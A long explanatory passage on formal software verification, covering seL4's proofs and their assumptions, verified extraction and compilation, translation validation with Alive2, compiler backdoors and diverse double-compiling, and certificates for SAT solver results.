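The model lets user programs change their own memory in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs too. It implies that seL4 never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and never follows a null pointer, as long as the team's assumptions hold. But it does not guarantee a useful scheduler, because a kernel that always ran the idle thread would also refine the abstract specification of 2009. Only the executable specification rules out such a kernel.

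Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could call the seL4 proof a proof that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the abstract specification uses simpler concepts and is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation.

### What the proof cost and what it exposed

The first proved version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which nine went into general tools and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The team thought a similar proof for another operating-system kernel would take six person-years.

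Most of the difficulty was in the invariants, which are properties that every operation must preserve. The team proved more than 150. One is that if object x refers to object y, seL4 can find x starting from y. This allows seL4 to remove all references to y when it deletes y. Any reference left behind would point to memory that may soon hold something else. Invariants took 80 per cent of the effort in the first refinement step, from the abstract to the executable specification.

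The 2009 paper also compared the cost with an industry estimate of $10,000 per line for software certified to a high security standard. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) corrected the estimate to $1,000 and called the earlier figure an embarrassing typo. At $362 per line, seL4 was still cheaper, but by much less than the 2009 paper had claimed.

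Testing and early use had found 16 faults in the C code before the team began its proof in earnest. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or incomplete updates. For example, the interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but the code checked for zero in one place. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed seL4 or opened a security hole.

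The errors in the design, such as missing checks on input from user programs, were more serious. The first refinement step led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of which concerned bugs. Slides by Heiser (2009), a team member, give a somewhat higher count of about 150 bugs in the design and 150 in the specification.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Users of seL4 mainly want to know whether one program can tamper with another or obtain its confidential data. The abstract specification does not state this directly, so the team proved further theorems about the specification.

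The integrity theorem starts from a policy that divides the system's threads and memory into groups and lists what each group may do to the others. If the system's capabilities conform to the policy, each group's operations change only what the policy allows that group to change. A companion theorem shows that no group can gain authority beyond the policy, so the integrity theorem still applies to the next operation. The policy must not let an untrusted group control another group or let groups pass capabilities to one another. These proofs took only 7.4 person-months, because the team could reason about the abstract specification and rely on refinement to extend the result to the C code.

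Confidentiality is harder to state because reading a secret does not change it. The theorem therefore compares two runs, starting from states that look the same to a group P. If the group now running may send information to P, the starting states must also look the same to that group. Everything else can differ, including other groups' secrets. After one step, the resulting states must still look the same to P.

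Refinement does not always preserve this property. Suppose a specification allows a public variable to become either 0 or 1. A program that sets it to 0 when a secret bit is 1, and to 1 otherwise, refines the specification but reveals the secret. The abstract scheduler had the same weakness because it could choose any thread. The team therefore removed such choices from a version of the specification and gave seL4 a fixed schedule for switching between groups. The whole effort took 40.7 person-months. The theorem requires all interrupts except the timer's to be off, so device drivers have to keep checking for new data.

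The proofs apply only to particular processors and settings. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements. Heiser (2026) expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm by mid-year, and seL4's developers have since announced it.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, on one platform | Yes, on one platform |
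| 32-bit Arm, able to host other operating systems | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with the newer real-time features | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |
| Several processor cores | No | No | No |

A buyer who hears that seL4 is "proved secure" has to ask which version the claim refers to, because no proof shows that the version for ordinary x86 computers prevents programs from learning each other's secrets.

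### What the developers assume

The seL4 project publishes its assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The last column below gives an example of what could happen if each assumption were false.

| Assumption | What it covers | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving seL4 | A program could resume with another program's values in its registers |
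| Boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines that set up the initial state | The invariants could be false from the start, and the theorems would not apply |
| Hardware works as specified | Processor and memory, within their operating conditions | A flipped bit could turn a capability into one for someone else's memory |
| Cache and address-translation management is correct | Clearing out stored copies of data and of address translations | A program could keep using an old translation to reach memory that now belongs to another |
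| seL4's own memory accesses behave as modelled | Conditions that the team identified by hand | seL4 could read or write the wrong location |
| Devices do not misuse direct memory access | Devices that write to memory without going through the processor | A faulty network card could overwrite seL4 itself |

The assumption about devices creates the most work for people who build systems on seL4. Ordinary drivers cannot break the kernel's protection, but a driver for a device with direct memory access can, so someone has to verify that driver too. Many processors have hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations accounts for it.

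The developers also assume that Isabelle's logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but they consider the assumptions in the table much more likely to cause trouble. On 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, a separate proof about the compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler.

### Faults found since 2009

seL4's developers report that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. They have found small defects in every class of unverified code. The record is their own, and it would not include a specification that users disliked. Still, people outside the project do look for bugs in seL4 and report them, and the ones they find are in the parts without proofs.

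seL4's release notes (2024) describe a crash in versions for Arm with several cores, caused by a null pointer, which the functional-correctness theorem rules out in verified configurations. seL4's release notes (2025) describe another crash, in an unverified x86 configuration that can host other operating systems. That fault had been there from version 4.0.0 to 13.0.0.

The crash reported in seL4's release notes (2026) is more troubling because it affected 32-bit Arm, the processor family with some of the strongest proofs. A program could ask seL4 to clean the cache for a page of memory that was no longer mapped. seL4 did not check for this, and the processor raised an error that could crash the system. The developers had assumed that cache operations do not affect seL4's behaviour, so the proof gave them no reason to look for this error. Two years earlier, they had fixed a crash in cache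 maintenance on 64-bit Arm that, according to Gerwin Klein, affected every version from 5.0.0 until 13.0.0.

### Attacks outside the model

Even when everything works as designed, some attacks exploit hardware features that the model leaves out. Suppose a spy program fills the processor's cache with its own data. seL4 then runs a second program, which reads one of two memory locations depending on a secret bit. The read displaces part of the spy's data from the cache, and which part depends on the location. When the spy program runs again, it times its reads of that data, and the slow one reveals the bit.

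The confidentiality theorem does not rule this out, because the model includes neither time nor cache contents. Klein and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that seL4 had known channels of this kind, and wrote that the theorem was "not an iron-clad statement of security".

Speculative execution makes the problem worse. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and starts on them early. It may read past the end of an array before it has finished checking the array's length. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the cache still holds traces of what it read, and an attacker can recover them by timing memory accesses. Researchers published the first such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, in 2018, after the seL4 team had completed its original confidentiality proof. A model in which the processor finishes each check before it continues doesn't include the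 forbidden read, so a proof based on that model can't rule out these attacks.

The theorem is still true of the model despite these attacks. But someone who relies on seL4 to protect a password from a program on the same processor needs other defences, such as clearing the cache between programs.

### Keeping the proofs up to date

seL4 changes, and its proofs have to change with it. The proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines by 2014, and Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, counts more than a million lines of proof. An automated system rechecks them after every change to the source and identifies the parts that no longer hold.

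The work a change requires depends less on its size than on how many invariants it disturbs. A local optimization that takes a day to write takes two or three days to prove. When the team added a system call that combined several existing ones, adjusting the proof took less than a week. Adding a capability for replying once to a message affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a year of one person's work, because the new capabilities appeared and disappeared during ordinary messages, which broke assumptions behind many other operations.

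Proving code correct can also limit its performance. The team hand-tuned the code that passes short messages, after which a message took 224 processor cycles. Proving this code exposed a few faults in rare cases, and the checks added to fix them raised the time to 259 cycles. Later work reduced it to 227, but the best unproved version took 188. Each new processor or feature adds more proof work. In 2024, seL4's developers counted proofs for 18 of 32 configurations.

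### AI systems and seL4's proofs

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can do some of this work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gave one representative seL4 theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Both models identified it as coming from seL4, but neither could correctly use `wp`, a tactic that works backwards from a desired result to what must be true beforehand. Several rounds of feedback with Isabelle's error messages did not help. This is weak evidence about current systems, since it concerns one theorem and both models are older than those that wrote the Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs.

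Larger tests are under way. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) prompts a model to write a complete Isabelle proof with a reason for each step. *PROMISE* (2026) uses 223 theorems from the seL4 repository and counts an attempt as successful only if Isabelle accepts the finished proof.

Such tests leave out some of the hardest work, finding the invariants and stating them correctly, because people have already done this for the existing theorems. Someone who adds a new kind of capability to seL4 first has to work out which invariants still hold and what should replace the others. A model that reliably proves existing theorems would reduce the work of maintaining the proofs, but its score would not show whether it could also revise the invariants.

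## From the proved program to the running binary

CompCert's theorem is about a function in Rocq, but its users run machine code. Rocq translates the function into OCaml, and an OCaml compiler turns the translation into that machine code. Any program proved in a proof assistant has to go through similar steps before a processor can run it, and a mistake in one of them can invalidate the guarantee.

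### What code extraction removes and replaces

Code extraction turns a program proved in a proof assistant into source code in an ordinary programming language. Filliâtre and Letouzey's *Program extraction* lists OCaml, Haskell and Scheme as the languages Coq can produce. The *Extract* chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations* uses insertion sort as its example. To insert a number into a sorted list, the Coq function compares it with the first element and either puts it in front or moves on to the rest of the list. OCaml can express all of this, so the extracted function looks almost the same.

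Other parts of a Rocq program have no equivalent in OCaml. Suppose a function `pred` takes a number n and a proof that n is greater than 0, and returns n − 1. The proof cannot affect the answer, so extraction erases it, and the OCaml version of `pred` takes only n. Erasure makes the program faster because it does not have to build the proofs. But it also removes the condition that n is greater than 0. Handwritten OCaml code can call `pred 0`, and the theorem about `pred` does not cover that call.

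Extraction can also replace one kind of data with another. Because counting with the successor operation is slow, users can tell Rocq to represent natural numbers as OCaml's built-in integers. On a 64-bit machine, the largest of these is 4,611,686,018,427,387,903, and adding 1 to it gives a negative number. The extracted program then violates the Rocq theorem that n is less than n + 1 for every natural number n. Rocq does not check that such a replacement is faithful. A library for arbitrarily large integers avoids the overflow, but the library then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

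In *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml*, Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau (2024) point out that anyone who runs an extracted program trusts the extraction process, Coq's kernel and the compiler that translates the extracted code. A compiled OCaml program also needs a runtime system, which manages its memory.

### Proved routes out of the proof assistant

Forster and colleagues wrote a new extractor in Coq and proved it correct, using MetaRocq's formal description of Coq's logic. OCaml has no official formal semantics, so they could not prove anything about OCaml source code. They had their extractor produce Malfunction instead, a small, formally defined language close to one the OCaml compiler uses internally.

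*Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19* guarantees that a complete expression has equivalent values in Coq and in the compiled code, provided that it depends on no axioms and produces simple data, such as a truth value or a list of numbers. The program may still use functions and elaborate types to compute that result. Forster and colleagues could not promise much more because, as they showed, even a simple exchange of functions between an extracted program and ordinary OCaml code can cause wrong behaviour or a crash.

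According to MetaRocq's documentation, the extractor relies on the Malfunction and OCaml compilers, and nobody has yet verified its translation of potentially infinite data. Rocq (2026) lists version 1.0.0 of the package, published in March. Rocq projects therefore now have a practical alternative to the standard extraction that CompCert uses, but those that switch still depend on OCaml's compiler and runtime.

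CertiCoq translates Rocq programs into Clight, one of the C-like languages inside CompCert. CompCert can then compile the Clight code to assembly, and its theorem covers that step. But a Rocq program never frees memory explicitly, so the C program needs a garbage collector to reclaim memory that is no longer in use. CertiCoq's garbage collector is handwritten in C and requires a separate correctness proof.

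CakeML goes furthest towards the hardware. Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens presented it in 2014 as a functional programming language with a verified compiler. Users can define a function in HOL4, and a tool writes a CakeML program for it and proves that the program computes that function. The compiler then produces machine code for several families of processors. Its theorem guarantees that the machine code behaves as the source program allows, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory. This exception is unavoidable because the source language has no memory limit. In 2019, the CakeML team also connected the theorem to a simple processor of their own, whose design they had proved correct.

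| Route | Output | Where the theorem stops | What users still trust below that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq's standard extraction | OCaml, Haskell or Scheme | No theorem about the extractor's code | Extractor, compiler and runtime |
| MetaRocq's extraction | Malfunction | Malfunction code that produces simple data | Malfunction and OCaml compilers, runtime |
| CertiCoq | Clight | The C program, or assembly code with CompCert | C runtime, assembler and linker |
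| CakeML | Machine code | A formal model of the processor | Processor, operating system, and the code for starting the program and for input and output |

All the proved routes also require trust in the kernel that checked the proof. They work only for programs written in a proof assistant or in CakeML, so they can't be used on an existing C program such as seL4.

### Checking one compilation at a time

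In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, in which a separate tool tries to prove, after each compiler run, that the output is a correct translation of that particular input. This avoids having to prove the compiler itself correct. They first used it for a compiler that generated C code from a language for control systems, and George Necula applied the idea to GCC in 2000. Pnueli and colleagues also recommended that one program search for the proof and another check it, so that the search program, like an AI prover, need not be trustworthy.

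The tool must decide what counts as a correct translation. Take the expression `x + 1 > x` again, where x is a 32-bit signed integer in C. A compiler that treats it as always true replaces it with 1. To justify this, a validator has to prove refinement between the source program S and the compiled program T:

On every input where S has no undefined behaviour, T has none either, and every result T can give is one S can give.

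If both programs always give a single result, the condition is short:

for every x, S is defined on x ⟹ T(x) = S(x)

In this example, T(x) is always 1. For every x below the largest value, 2,147,483,647, x + 1 is greater than x, so S also returns 1. At the largest value, the addition overflows. C leaves signed overflow undefined, so the condition requires nothing for this input and refinement holds.

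The result changes if overflow wraps around to the smallest integer, as the addition instructions of common processors do.

| x | S(x) if overflow is undefined | S(x) if overflow wraps around | T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,147,483,646 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,147,483,647 | Undefined, so any result is allowed | 0 | 1 |

With wraparound, S is defined on every input and returns 0 on the largest, so T does not refine it. The replacement is therefore wrong for unsigned integers, which C requires to wrap around, and for signed integers in CompCert, which defines signed overflow the same way. Even in ordinary C, a compiler could not replace 1 with `x + 1 > x`, because this would introduce undefined behaviour.

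A validator can give this problem to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula about numbers, bits or memory. Here, x satisfies the formula if S is defined on x and S(x) differs from 1. If the solver proves that no such x exists, refinement holds for all four billion inputs. If it finds one, that x is a counterexample a developer can test.

In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr chose refinement over equivalence because compilers often change a program's meaning in permitted ways. Leroy chose refinement for CompCert for the same reason.

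### Alive2 and the bugs in LLVM

LLVM is a collection of components used in compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift. It had about 2.6 million lines of code in 2021, far too many to prove correct by the methods used for CompCert. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a validator for LLVM's optimizations that requires no changes to LLVM. The validator takes a function in LLVM's intermediate language before and after optimization, translates both versions into formulas, and uses the SMT solver Z3 to search for an input on which refinement fails.

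Undefined behaviour makes this harder in LLVM than in the example above. When some additions overflow in LLVM, the result is a special value called poison, which spreads through later arithmetic and causes undefined behaviour only if the program depends on it in certain ways, such as by using it to choose a branch. This lets LLVM move an addition earlier, to a point where the program might not need the result.

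One of the bugs Alive2 found involved adding four signed 8-bit numbers a, b, c and d. LLVM replaced ((a + b) + c) + d with (a + c) + (b + d), which is faster to calculate because two of the additions can be done at once. The two sums are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but the new one can overflow when the original doesn't. If a and c are 100 and b and d are −100, the original gives 0, then 100, then 0. The new one begins with 100 + 100, which is more than 127, the largest signed 8-bit number, so the result is poison instead of 0. The fix was to stop treating overflow in the new additions as poison.

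The team ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's optimization tests. It reported 121 violations of refinement, 15 of which came from faults in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail this kind of check. The team reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, and 28 were fixed by the time the paper appeared. The functions had passed LLVM's own tests for years because those tests mostly compare the output with the text a developer expects.

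Some violations revealed disagreement about what LLVM's language means. Its `select` instruction chooses between two values, and the official description did not specify what happens if one of them is poison. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible answers, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones, which had led to wrong compiled programs. A validator needs one definition, so the team had to help LLVM's developers agree on one, and they contributed to eight changes in the language's reference document.

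Alive2 limits its running time, its memory use and the number of loop iterations it examines. If it examines 64 passes through a loop, it misses a fault that appears only on the hundredth. The following figures combine the team's results for five real programs, including the database SQLite. They cover about 24,400 cases in which an optimization changed a function, so the same function can be counted more than once.

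| Result | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement proved within the limits | 5,364 | 22% |
| Violation found | 84 | 0.3% |
| Out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
| Used a feature that Alive2 did not support | 12,840 | 53% |

Most of the violations came from a single incorrect optimization that LLVM's developers were already working to replace. Because so few of its proofs succeeded, Alive2 could not certify a whole program like SQLite. In a separate test, it detected 29 of 36 known bugs. One of the seven it missed needed about 65,000 loop iterations to appear, and five involved a simplification in how Alive2 treats memory. A bug report from Alive2 is therefore much stronger evidence than a result with no bugs. Users also have to trust Alive2's 23,000 lines of C++, the Z3 solver, and the LLVM code that reads the programs.

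### From seL4's C code to its binary

The team behind seL4 wanted a guarantee about one particular binary. They had tried CompCert but could not be sure that its definition of C, written in Coq, agreed with the Isabelle definition used in seL4's proof. The two could differ where an operating-system kernel deliberately breaks the rules of C. According to *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), CompCert also optimizes such code much less well than GCC, which industry prefers.

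Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), instead checked the output of unmodified GCC. They started from the formal description of the C code that the earlier seL4 proof used, so that description no longer has to agree with the C standard, as long as the binary agrees with the description.

A function that averages two unsigned integers i and j shows how the method works:

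1. The C code returns (i + j) / 2, and a translator converts it into a graph of simple operations.
2. GCC produces an instruction that adds two registers, an instruction that shifts the result one bit to the right, and a return instruction.
3. A decompiler in HOL4 turns the machine code into a mathematical function, (r1 + r0) shifted right by one bit. It also proves that this function matches a detailed formal model of the Arm processor.
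4. Another translator converts the function into a graph of the same kind as the first.
5. SMT solvers prove that if r0 and r1 start with the values of i and j, both graphs return the same number.

The proof shows only that the two versions agree. If i and j are both 2,147,483,648, their sum wraps around to 0, and both versions return 0 as the average. The earlier proof of seL4 addresses whether the C code does what people want.

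Loops need more work, because a solver cannot follow an unlimited number of iterations. The tool looks for a point in the compiled loop that corresponds to a point in the C loop. It then proves by induction that each time the binary reaches the first point, the C program reaches the second with matching values. For 33 of the 43 loops, the first plausible relation between the values was enough for the proof.

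Sewell and colleagues tried two of GCC's optimization levels. A success in the table is a complete proof for one function.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Successes | 234 | 145 |
| Failed proofs | 0 | 18 |
| Not attempted to the end | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

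At GCC's optimisation level 1, the tool proved every function that the earlier seL4 proof covered, except two optional fast routines that contain direct hardware operations. Most of the other functions it did not prove were 21 that control the hardware, which the earlier proof had also left out. At level 2, GCC rearranged some loops so much that the tool could not match them. Level 1 makes system calls 15 to 20 per cent slower. Decompiling the binary with full proofs took another six to eight hours.

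The team found no faults in GCC during this work, partly because seL4's developers had already worked around the ones they knew about. They did find small mismatches between how GCC and the proof treated C. For example, C compilers may assume that a program does not use the same memory address for two incompatible types of data. seL4 has to reuse memory in this way, and the earlier proof had not dealt with the rule. The team strengthened the conditions in the C model and made a few changes to seL4's source code.

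The result removed GCC from the trusted computing base but added the validation tool, including its SMT solvers. The step that converted the decompiled functions into graphs was also unproved. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C*, a 2014 follow-up, aimed to repeat the solvers' reasoning with more dependable tools.

In 2021, the seL4 team extended the method to 64-bit RISC-V. This was difficult because the number of values a solver has to rule out grows exponentially with the length of a machine word. According to the seL4 website, the binary code of the Arm and 64-bit RISC-V versions now implements the specification. However, *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) reports that the tool still had to catch up with changes to seL4 and GCC. Spinale was rewriting it, and had finished the part that checks proofs but not the part that searches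 for them. Someone who builds the latest seL4 with a recent compiler cannot assume that the 2013 or 2021 result applies.

### Proving the compiler once or checking every run

A proved compiler takes a great deal of work to build but almost no extra work for each program it compiles. CompCert took three person-years, and its users benefit from that work without needing any proof tools. But every new optimization needs its own proof, which is one reason CompCert has fewer optimizations than GCC.

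Translation validation has the opposite trade-offs. The validator does not depend on how the compiler reached its result, so a new optimization may need no extra work. Trustworthy Systems, which hosts Sewell's 2017 thesis on the method, emphasizes this flexibility. But someone has to run the validator for every build, and it may fail even if the compiler made no mistake. The developer must then improve the validator, rewrite the source code or switch off an optimization. The validator can also need changes when the compiler changes. Sewell and colleagues had to adjust how theirs recognized GCC's use of the stack each time they moved to another version.

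Validation was a reasonable choice for seL4 because the code is small, has few complicated loops, and already had a proof in Isabelle. For a company that compiles many different control programs, CompCert's single proof is likely to take less work. A compiler can also combine the methods. In CompCert, unproved code chooses the registers and a proved checker checks the choice, so the unproved code can use any strategy.

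### Bugs found around proved code

Even if a proved program is translated correctly, the code that connects it to files, networks and other software can still contain errors. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three proved systems that keep data consistent across several computers: Microsoft's IronFleet, and Verdi and Chapar, whose developers extracted them from Coq to OCaml. Fonseca's team found 16 bugs through testing and code review.

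| Layer | Bugs | Where | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved code for networks, files and clients | 11 | Eight in Verdi, three in Chapar | Chapar assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but it can |
| Specification | 2 | One in IronFleet, one in Chapar | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet | The build tool could accept a program after the prover had crashed |

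Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved protocols that keep the computers in agreement. Protocol bugs are common in unproved systems and very hard to find by testing, so this is good evidence that the proofs were worth having. But the bugs in the surrounding code could crash a server or lose data. Most were at the boundary between proved and unproved code, where one side relied on something the other did not provide. The researchers built tests for this boundary that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

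In April 2026, a similar test of lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents wrote and proved in Lean, gave a similar result. Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, describes the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation from the library so that the AI model Claude would not give up early on learning that the code had been proved. Claude then set up 16 fuzzing programs, which ran the library on about 106 million generated inputs over about 19 hours.

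The fuzzing exposed two faults. The first was in lean-zip's ZIP archive parser, which no theorems covered. A ZIP file records the compressed size of its contents, and the parser requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes could therefore crash the program.

The second fault, in Lean's runtime, was more serious. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for information about the array. It calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the operating system write almost any amount of data there, so a read could overwrite neighbouring memory. Another crafted ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger this. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and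 a repair was awaiting approval when Gopinathan published the result.

| Layer | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| Proved compression and decompression | No memory faults found |
| Unproved archive parser | Crash caused by a false size |
| Lean's runtime | Memory overflow caused by a very large size |

Both faults described in Gopinathan's article were outside the code that the theorems covered, although the title suggests a faulty proof. The proved code showed no memory errors, but the main theorem doesn't mention them. It states that decompression restores the original data. The absence of memory errors probably owes more to Lean itself, which prevents many mistakes that are common in C. A Lean program without any theorems might have done as well in this part of the test, though it could still have returned the wrong data.

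If a malicious file can take over a user's computer, it matters little to the user whether the fault is in the library or its runtime. The lean-zip proof could not rule out either fault unless someone also verified the parser and the runtime, or replaced them with already verified code.

### A back door that is not in the source code

All of these faults were accidents. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a deliberate attack on the last steps of the chain in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It works as follows:

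1. The attacker changes a compiler's source code so that, when it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change. When the compiler recognizes its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, keeps the resulting binary, and restores the original source code.

Anyone who now builds the compiler from its clean source code has to use the attacker's binary, which puts both changes back. Reading the source code of the compiler or the password program would not reveal the changes, and neither would a proof about that code, because the code is correct.

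The attack survives because most compilers compile their own source code, so people build each new version with an older binary. Bootstrapping from a trustworthy starting point avoids relying on that binary. In 2023, the Guix project, which distributes free software, built its collection from a 357-byte program, small enough for a person to check in machine code. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and so on up to GCC. An existing operating-system kernel and some existing tools still had to run the steps, so an attacker could in principle hide malicious code in them.

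CakeML's developers bootstrapped their compiler inside HOL4. They used HOL4 to prove exactly which bytes the compiler produces when given its own source code. Together with the compiler's correctness theorem, this theorem shows that those bytes are a correct version of the compiler. No compiler binary translated the source code, so none could insert a back door. HOL4 itself runs on compiled code, but an attacker who tampered with that code would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem about this particular program.

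David A. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, tests a compiler binary that people already use. Suppose A is the suspect binary, its supposed source code is available, and T is an unrelated compiler for the same language:

1. Compile A's source code with T. The resulting binary, B, should behave like A, but its machine code will be different because T generates code in its own way.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with B. Call the result C.
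3. Compile A's source code with A itself, and compare the output with C bit by bit.

If A does not contain Thompson's back door, A and B implement the same source code and should produce identical output. If it does, A inserts the back door into its output and B does not, so the two files differ. Wheeler demonstrated the method on several compilers, including GCC.

The compiler T may have bugs, or even a back door, as long as it translates A's source code correctly and does not contain the same attack. The compilation must also be repeatable, since a compiler that writes the current time into its output would fail the comparison even if there were no attack. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source code, which may still contain bugs or back doors, so someone still has to inspect the source or prove it correct.

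## Certificates for the answers of SAT solvers

Alive2 and the seL4 team's check of GCC's output both accept a compilation when a solver reports that no counterexample exists. Solvers are large programs tuned for speed, and such a report gives the user nothing to inspect. Researchers have addressed this problem most thoroughly for SAT solvers, which handle only true-or-false variables. Many SMT solvers contain a SAT solver.

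### Why "unsatisfiable" needs a proof

A SAT solver works on a formula made of clauses. A clause consists of literals joined by "or", and each literal is a variable or its negation. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

If the formula is satisfiable, the solver prints values that satisfy it, and anyone can check them by going through the clauses. An unsatisfiable formula has no such values, and trying every combination is infeasible, since 100 variables already allow more than 10³⁰ of them.

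Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, studied a problem that gives examples of both cases. The problem is whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, which is three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They found such a division for n = 7824, and a computer can check it in a second. No such division exists for n = 7825, and their proof of this takes up almost 200 terabytes.

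### Refuting four clauses

A much smaller example comes from Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Each of the four possible assignments makes one of these clauses false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. A certificate proves this without trying every assignment. It adds new clauses, each justified by the earlier ones, and ends with the empty clause, which can never be true because it has no literals.

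The checker relies on unit propagation, the rule that if all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. To check a new clause, it assumes that all the clause's literals are false and propagates until some existing clause has only false literals. This contradiction shows that the new clause follows from the existing ones. The method is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP.

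For the four clauses, the certificate adds x as clause 5 and then the empty clause as clause 6.

| New clause | Clause used | What the checker concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 5: x | Assumption | x is false |
| | 1: x ∨ y | y must be true |
| | 2: x ∨ ¬y | Both literals are false, so clause 5 follows |
| 6: empty | 5: x | x must be true |
| | 3: ¬x ∨ y | y must be true |
| | 4: ¬x ∨ ¬y | Both literals are false, so the empty clause follows |

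The second check starts without an assumption because the empty clause has no literals. Solvers can produce such certificates with little extra work. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver learns a new clause that rules out the same mistake. Most learned clauses pass the RUP check, so the solver only has to write them down.

### What DRAT and LRAT add

DRAT, short for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology", extends RUP partly by letting a certificate record that the solver has deleted a clause, so the checker no longer has to search it. Deletion is safe because it can only make a formula easier to satisfy.

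DRAT also allows a proof to add some clauses that don't follow from the others. Suppose a formula contains x ∨ y, and ¬y appears nowhere in it. The clause y does not follow, because y might be false in an assignment that satisfies the formula. But changing y to true in that assignment cannot make any clause false, so adding y keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable. This is enough for a refutation, because if every step preserves satisfiability and the last one adds the empty clause, the original formula was unsatisfiable.

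The general rule, called RAT, lets a solver add a clause C containing a literal l if, for every clause D that contains ¬l, the clause made of the literals of C and the rest of D passes the RUP check. Making l true then turns any assignment that satisfies the old formula but not C into one that satisfies both.

Some of the most useful shortcuts in SAT solving depend on this rule. In the Pythagorean problem, the two parts are interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues could put the number 2520 in the first part without loss of generality. The clauses don't imply this choice, but DRAT can express it.

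DRAT is easy for solvers to write but expensive to check, because the checker has to find the clauses that lead to each contradiction. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT, which adds hints that list these clauses in order. With x as 1 and y as 2, the LRAT certificate for the example is:

`5 1 0 1 2 0`
`6 0 5 3 4 0`

The first line adds clause 5, which consists of literal 1. A zero marks the end of the clause, followed by the hints 1 and 2 and another zero. The second line adds clause 6, which has no literals, with the hints 5, 3 and 4. These are the clauses in the table, in the same order.

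An LRAT checker only has to follow the hints, which makes it simple enough to prove correct. Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen proved cake_lpr correct in HOL4 and compiled it with CakeML, so the guarantee covers its machine code. Nobody has to trust the solver or the tool that adds the hints, since a mistake in either can only make the check fail.

Even simple checkers can be wrong if nobody has proved them correct. Philipp found that three established tools accept "proofs" that satisfiable formulas are unsatisfiable. One, lrat-check, accepts an empty clause with no hints. Another, lrat-trim 0.2.0, can use a clause such as x ∨ ¬x as if it forced a value. The third, drat-trim, reads numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it reads −010 ("variable 10 is false") as −8 and finds a contradiction with "variable 8 is true".

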